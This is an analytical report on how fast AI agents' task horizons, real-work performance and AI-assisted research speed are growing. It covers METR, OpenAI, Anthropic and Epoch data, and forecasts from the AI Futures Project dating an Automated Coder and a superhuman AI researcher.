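On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests focused on public models and on abilities that matter for AI research. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, along with more open-ended ones.

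The growth continued on work with a checkable answer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace of doubling every seven months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the best model is near the top of Cotra's range with six weeks left in the year.

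*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that companies could quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models, while it was a small part of their budgets, but that once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. METR's figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far, though the predicted period has another year left.

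Results on work that needs judgement were much weaker. In one task METR had models design new tests of AI, like those its own researchers produce, and staff graded the proposals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The proposals had still improved somewhat. According to Faisal, those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model's had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

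It is hard to turn that into a rate of progress, because METR has few judgement tasks and two grades on a coarse scale are not enough to calculate a doubling time. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates, so the week-long horizon depends heavily on how well METR's staff can guess the length of tasks that nobody has been timed doing.

A plausible reason for the gap between the two kinds of task is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. METR also needs automatic checking for most of its tasks, so it has been measuring AI on the kind of work that developers can most easily train it to do. If skill acquired on checkable work carries over to the rest, judgement should improve along the same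 curve, with a delay. Otherwise, the time horizon could reach a year while AI remained a poor judge of what to do next.

A separate METR experiment from July measured progress on an open-ended problem. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, and found from interviews that most of this time goes on ideas that fail. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend on the problem, and worked out the budget at which people would achieve as much for the money. The highest break-even budget for any model was $3,300, and beyond that people were better value. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5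 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable, but many of them unoriginal. Stronger models have come out since, and METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain. Still, the results are what one would expect if agents did well early in an open-ended problem and poorly later on.

### Extrapolating to a month and a year

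If the horizon keeps doubling, the time it takes to reach a target length is log₂(target ÷ current horizon) times the doubling time. For the current horizon at 80% success, we use METR's latest published figure, 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, from May 2026. We count a work-month as 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour work-year.

Going from 3.1 hours to 167 is a 54-fold increase, or 5.8 doublings. That would take about 21 months, until January 2028, if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and 40 months, until September 2029, if it doubles every seven. A work-year is 645 times as long as 3.1 hours, or 9.3 doublings. The table also shows the same calculation for 50% success, starting from 40 hours in November 2026.

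| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work-month, 80% | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year, 50% | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One work-year, 80% | February 2029 | October 2031 |

The largest assumption is that the doubling time stays constant. The fast column uses the latest pace throughout, while the slow column returns to the 2019 to 2025 average. Their dates for work-year tasks at 80% success differ by more than two and a half years. Neither column accounts for growth slowing because money or chips run short, or speeding up because AI is doing the research.

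The starting point matters less. If every horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates shift by 1.2 doublings, or about four months in the fast column and eight in the slow one. The calculation also assumes the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR finds the two trends very similar over the long run, but they can separate for a while. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was no better than older models at 80%. The 50% horizon was about eleven times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 and about five times for the Mythos preview.

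A further assumption is that each doubling of task length from a day to a month adds as much difficulty as it does in the present suite. Nobody has data on this, and collecting it would be expensive. Paying four people to attempt a single 2,000-hour task would cost $1.2 million at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. Any claim that a model has a one-year horizon will therefore depend on estimates of human time, much as the week-long claim already does.

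The dates apply to tasks like METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons on the METR scale are 33 to 41 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and Google. If that ratio stayed the same, it would add a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half in the fast column and three years in the slow one. AI would then reach a horizon of one work-year on real work, at 80% success, between 2030 and 2034. But Naam finds that the ratio has been growing, and if so, these delays are too short.

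### What managing a project adds

METR's tasks are self-contained, so neither the people nor the models need to know anything about the organisation that wants the work done. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could finish in two hours, which is less than an experienced member of staff would manage. A month-long horizon would therefore mean a month of a newcomer's work, with the instructions already written. But in a real project, writing the instructions is often the difficult part. Somebody has to find out what the client wants, divide the work into tasks and decide what counts as finished, so a good share of the managing is done before a task is fit for METR's suite.

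Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. The models never have to coordinate or compete with other agents, they seldom have to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A project manager deals with all of these at once, because colleagues disagree, budgets run out, and an email to a customer cannot be unsent. Steady growth on long technical tasks is good evidence that AI will take over more of the technical work within projects, but weak evidence about the rest of the work. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR found in follow-up work that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a program checked it.

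Reliability is another difference. A project manager who got one task in five badly wrong would soon lose the job. METR does not publish horizons for success rates such as 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 that far gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That is too far from the data to be a reliable estimate, but it suggests how much shorter the horizon could be at high reliability than at 80%. People cope with unreliable colleagues by checking their work and catching errors early, and an AI that could do that for its own work would not need a 99% horizon to run a project. METR scores finished tasks as pass or fail, so it does not measure that ability separately.

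## How AI does on real work and in AI companies' own research

AI companies can observe much of what METR's tests leave out, because their researchers give agents real work all day, with vague instructions, tools that break, and code that wasn't written for a test. OpenAI began publishing figures on this in September 2026. Google has since done the same, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

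### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI described its method for such estimates in an earlier report of the same name, in September. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI then dropped the tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need. It updated the method for November, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable, but the new method probably has much the same weaknesses. Nobody timed a person doing the work, and an AI may misjudge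 whether another AI succeeded. Dropping the uncertain cases also favours tasks with a clear result, which AI does best.

Researchers also choose what to delegate. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the November report, includes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The trend would overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, and understate it if they gave better models harder tasks. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work as the year went on, which makes understatement at least as likely as overstatement.

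Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives OpenAI's breakdown, but the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

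An agent that monitors a training run reads numbers and reports when something looks wrong, while one that writes serving code has to produce something that works inside a large system that other people keep changing. The broader categories in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* follow the same pattern for August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If monitoring jobs tend to be short, length may explain some of the spread.

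An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. If a researcher needs 20 minutes to hand over a three-hour task and check the result, delegating it to an agent with a 46% success rate saves about an hour on average. This helps explain why the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and why a tenth of them used $23,000 or more. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of the agents' value.

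### Sixteen minutes

The writer Ramez Naam reads the companies' data as evidence that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does on real work. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Benchmark scores imply task lengths of about nine hours and six hours, respectively, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, implied a gap of more than 100-fold.

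Sixteen minutes is a generous reading of OpenAI's data, because Naam raised the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures. The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation. Naam gets it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and from a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Nine hours is plausible, because METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, and if its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as it was for the Mythos preview, it would be about eight hours.

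Much of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR uses the time newcomers need, and a researcher who works in the code every day may need only a tenth as long, so a 16-minute job at OpenAI could be a job of two or three hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts this but points out that the gaps, factors of 33 and 41, are well above ten. Vague instructions, unreliable tools and the lack of an automatic check could plausibly account for the remaining factor of three or four.

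The choice of 80% matters more, especially for Naam's second claim, that AI is improving on real work much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Suppose 15% of the jobs that researchers hand over fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a request that makes no sense. A flawless agent would then score 85%. A real agent would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible jobs to reach 80% overall, and a better model gains little at that level because it can't prevent many of the remaining failures.

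OpenAI's two headline figures allow a rough test of this with METR's formula, using the midpoint of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task length.

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row comes from extending a line through two points to tasks about a tenth as long, so its exact minutes are not very reliable, even though the October figure matches Naam's. The difference between the rows is more informative. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, which by the five-point rule means a doubling every 3.7 months. Real work at 50% success has kept up fairly well, doubling every five months, but at 80% success it has hardly improved. Naam is therefore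 right that real work lags behind the benchmarks at 80% success, but OpenAI's own data do not show a general slowdown.

Which success rate to use depends on whether anyone checks the work. For a researcher who reads every result, 50% is useful. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% was a low bar and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. His objection is sound for an agent that runs a project unsupervised.

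Commentators who doubt that AI will transform the economy soon have welcomed Naam's argument. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart to argue for relying on market indicators over benchmark trends. But benchmarks can also understate progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has pointed out that AI's scores on mathematics tests did not rise much faster than before in the year it began to solve Millennium Prize problems.

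### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

Naam's data come from inside two AI companies and cover short pieces of work within larger projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

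A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is barely improving outside benchmarks, because people do this kind of work for money and the standard is a professional's finished product. The latest score still calls for some caution, since Anthropic published it for its own model and developers have had a year to train on similar jobs. Freelance projects also start from a finished brief and seldom involve coordinating a team, so the index measures whether AI can deliver a defined project. That is more than METR's tasks require but less than managing a project requires.

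Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a stricter trial in November 2026. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

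On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that cannot see that someone else's version is better will have trouble seeing what is wrong with its own, so Epoch's result is evidence against the idea that agents will make up for their unreliability by checking their own work. The result comes from one organisation with high standards and a small number of tasks. Epoch's staff were also grading the kind of work they do themselves, so they may have noticed faults that many employers would overlook.

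### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI agents that can't match an employee can still make employees faster. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. In conclusions quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

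The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved their scores on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Much of this acceleration depends on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 before METR included those models.

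Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic did at least have reason to resist that judgement, because its August risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers and said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since told investors that it has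 crossed its own threshold for a doubling, citing what it expects from its next models.

Anthropic staff's well-known estimate of how much AI speeds up their work deserves little weight. In informal Slack polls, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had also criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff.

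The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the chart. Mythos came from a much larger training run than the models before it, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After adjusting for that, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the chart was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Shlegeris is right about that, but it means outsiders can debate only the weaker evidence.

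Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against its rivals than against its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its earlier models may have been less well tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. OpenAI's index suggests a milder change. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024. The two periods overlap, so this comparison understates any recent change, but the increase is still far from a doubling.

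OpenAI has published another measure, perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved a great deal since, up to GPT-6.2. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text, and Ord suspects that the pattern is an artefact of the measurement. If the pattern is real, OpenAI made almost all its gains from 2023 to 2025 by other means, such as training models to reason, and recently began to gain from the first stage as well.

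### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. If it rose only to 1.4, as Ord estimates, and AI's share is the same, AI added about 0.3.

The timing fits METR's explanation, since the line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. METR also thinks other causes played a large part at first. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains well why it lasted a year. Most of the argument for the 80% figure is redacted.

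Doubling a company's pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion.

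Better algorithms in turn require researchers' time and computers on which to test ideas. A common simplification in economics treats the two as equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed rises over time. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed, with a wide margin of error, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

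The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of them comes from the Slack polls. Kwa (2026) provides a firmer starting point. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, several standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output more than doubled. Kwa, who is also at METR, says colleagues there disagree. If Cotra's steps are run in reverse, doubling research labour speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.4 times and overall progress by about 1.2 times. Kwa's estimate is a minimum and predates the three unreleased models, but the increase in code output alone is far too small to explain a doubled pace.

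The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano favour a different explanation. As Naam summarises their work, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. This conflicts with METR's view less than it seems, because METR ruled out only training compute, and Anthropic may also have spent more on experiments, data and staff. The two explanations may overlap. When a company pays for thousands of agents to write code and run experiments, an economist can count that spending as a larger input, while METR can count the same agents as AI doing research.

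Even sceptics give decent support to the claim that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled on tasks that are easy to grade, though most of them dispute the size of the speed-up. How much of it AI caused is much less certain, and matters more for the future. A speed-up caused by higher spending will fade when spending stops growing so fast, but one caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups through recursive self-improvement, in which each better model helps build the next. Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of METR's report. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

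### Who runs the project

Staff at Anthropic told METR that the company does faster research mainly with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions are only beginning to appear. That could change quickly. Anthropic's own figures show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

People at OpenAI still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The amount of text grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. Agents that need this much help can still save their supervisors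 a great deal of time.

An agent's success rate on single tasks does not settle how it would do on a whole project. If a project consisted of five tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent with a 46% success rate had to get each one right the first time, it would finish the project about 2% of the time. Yet Fable 5.2 delivered professional-quality work on 41% of freelance projects. The parts of those projects may be easier than research at OpenAI, or the agent may repair many of its mistakes along the way, and probably both are true. Agents can evidently complete some multi-step projects today if somebody else has written the brief, but these results offer only hints about whether agents can write the brief themselves.

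The best of those hints is about where OpenAI's ideas come from. Its post-training and safety staff said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the staff who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another told the company that people are still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

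## Models that turn trends into dates

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared computers with brains to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or by the age of about thirty. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have used 10⁴¹. Cotra spread probability over these two figures and several in between as estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, to find the year when somebody could afford a training run of each size. The median date was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra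 moved it to around 2040. AI companies have since trained models with more than a hundred times the lower figure, and economic growth has not changed on anything like the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That rules out the earliest dates but leaves a range of about 15 orders of magnitude in the computation needed, and the comparison with brains gives little help in narrowing it.

### The AI Futures Model

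The AI Futures Project starts from measurements of AI at work instead. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and the forecaster Eli Lifland leads much of its modelling. Its *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of 2025, covers the path from today's coding assistants to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

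The model's main quantity is effective compute, E, which is training compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S:

E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

If a company uses ten times as much compute as it did two years ago, and its algorithms now need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute (E) has grown 30-fold. The model projects the amount of compute (C) from trends in spending and chips. Algorithmic efficiency (S) grows through research, which requires computers for experiments, people or AI to write the code, and what the project calls research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. As E rises, AI writes more of the code and chooses more of the experiments, which makes S, and therefore E, grow faster.

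Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends largely on two numbers, m and β. Each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste, and each doubling of software efficiency takes β doublings of research effort, because the easiest ideas are found first. If m is greater than β, better taste alone makes each doubling come sooner than the last, until physical limits intervene. In the first version of the model, Lifland's estimates gave a 38% chance of this. Half the simulated runs took more than five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland thought two years was more likely and Kokotajlo a year and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips. In August 2026 they made the model more cautious by adding the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it benefits from a better algorithm.

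The loop has most of its effect once AI can do all the coding, so the date of that milestone matters a lot. The project calls it the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and since August it has had three ways of producing one.

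The original model uses METR's time horizon. A forecaster picks the horizon at which AI could replace the engineers, and the model calculates the effective compute needed to reach it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. The best AI managed 1.5 hours in April 2026, which is 12 doublings short of three years of work and 10.4 short of one year. With constant doubling times, Kokotajlo's old numbers give October 2031 and his new ones September 2029. His median forecast moved to mid-2028, earlier than both, because the forecasting model lets doubling times shorten as AI improves.

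How much shorter they get is a matter of opinion, and the assumption can move the date by years. It is also unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. For these reasons, in August the AI Futures Project came to prefer a second method, which uses coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relation and guess how much a company would be earning when it developed an Automated Coder. The index has been rising about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, and Anthropic has grown that fast for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon, and use five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate.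 This is the least direct measure of the three because companies can also raise revenue without better models, for instance by giving customers a larger share of their chips.

### The uplift calculation

The project also published a version of the uplift method simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. If that part doubles every D months, the time until uplift grows from its present value u₀ to the Automated Coder's value u\* is

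months = D × log₂[(u\* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The part due to AI (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs that the project discusses.

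| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4× | 5 months | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 4× | 3.6 months | 2.66 | 10 | June 2027 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The 4× comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04× is the low end of a METR study of developers, which found gains of 4 to 20%. METR thought those numbers were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo's 2× is his judgement of a value between the two, based partly on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was speeding up AI research overall by 1.7×.

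For uplift, the target matters much less than the starting point. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 for an Automated Coder, but using 32 instead of 20 adds only 3.5 months at a five-month doubling time. The target matters more for time horizons, because the plausible targets lie further apart. Kokotajlo cut his target from three years of work to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at the doubling times he has used.

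The doubling time is harder to establish. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025, and 4 with one the company began using internally no more than seven months later. The part due to AI rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model, the Mythos preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, the level is wrong but the doubling time is right. But the first figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable. If the first figure had been 1.5, there would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

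A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection. If AI makes engineers enormously faster but can do nothing without them, a company that dismisses them can't produce any code. Suppose AI does a share f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Uplift is then 1/(1 − f), so an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work. The last 5% could be the easiest part to automate, or it could take a decade. The full model assumes that AI eventually does every coding task better than people. That seems right in the long run, but a smooth rise in uplift to 20 would not be evidence for it.

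All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate sources would be, because the same few people chose all the inputs after publishing their views on the date, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute. The project concedes that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs.

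### The revisions

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, was the project's first forecast, written as a month-by-month story of the next few years. In the story, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Readers took this as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 was only their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that any story that detailed is inevitably unlikely.

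The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. Among the milestones in the table, a superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
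|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | after 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, new evidence about this speed-up brought the dates forward. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this to derive a speed-up from AI alone of 1.7 times, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2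 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). In August, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

Several simple extrapolations gave the team its new dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
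| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last row gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. The team got it by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. So few runs met that condition that either events may have taken an unlikely path or the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Early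 results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with experts on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. But OpenAI's post-training and safety staff still credit people with all their main ideas, which would be surprising if AI's taste had generally caught up. The date also moves later when the team keeps only runs with a 1.2-times speed-up in May.

All of these dates depend on METR's estimate, which has a wide range. At its low end of 1.3 times, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, and the November surprise largely disappears. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development down. Since August, the project's own forecasts have also assumed that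 companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or the companies to hold AI back should expect later dates.

### Keeping score against *AI 2027*

The scenario is detailed enough that the team could also forecast by measuring how fast events were following it. If events follow the same path at a fraction of the speed, the time to each milestone is divided by that fraction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February and revised this to about 75% in July. By August the project's range was 70 to 90%. The scenario, published in April 2025, placed the Automated Coder around the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the pace, that becomes 2.33 years, or the middle of 2027. At 70% the date is October 2027, and at 90% it is March 2027.

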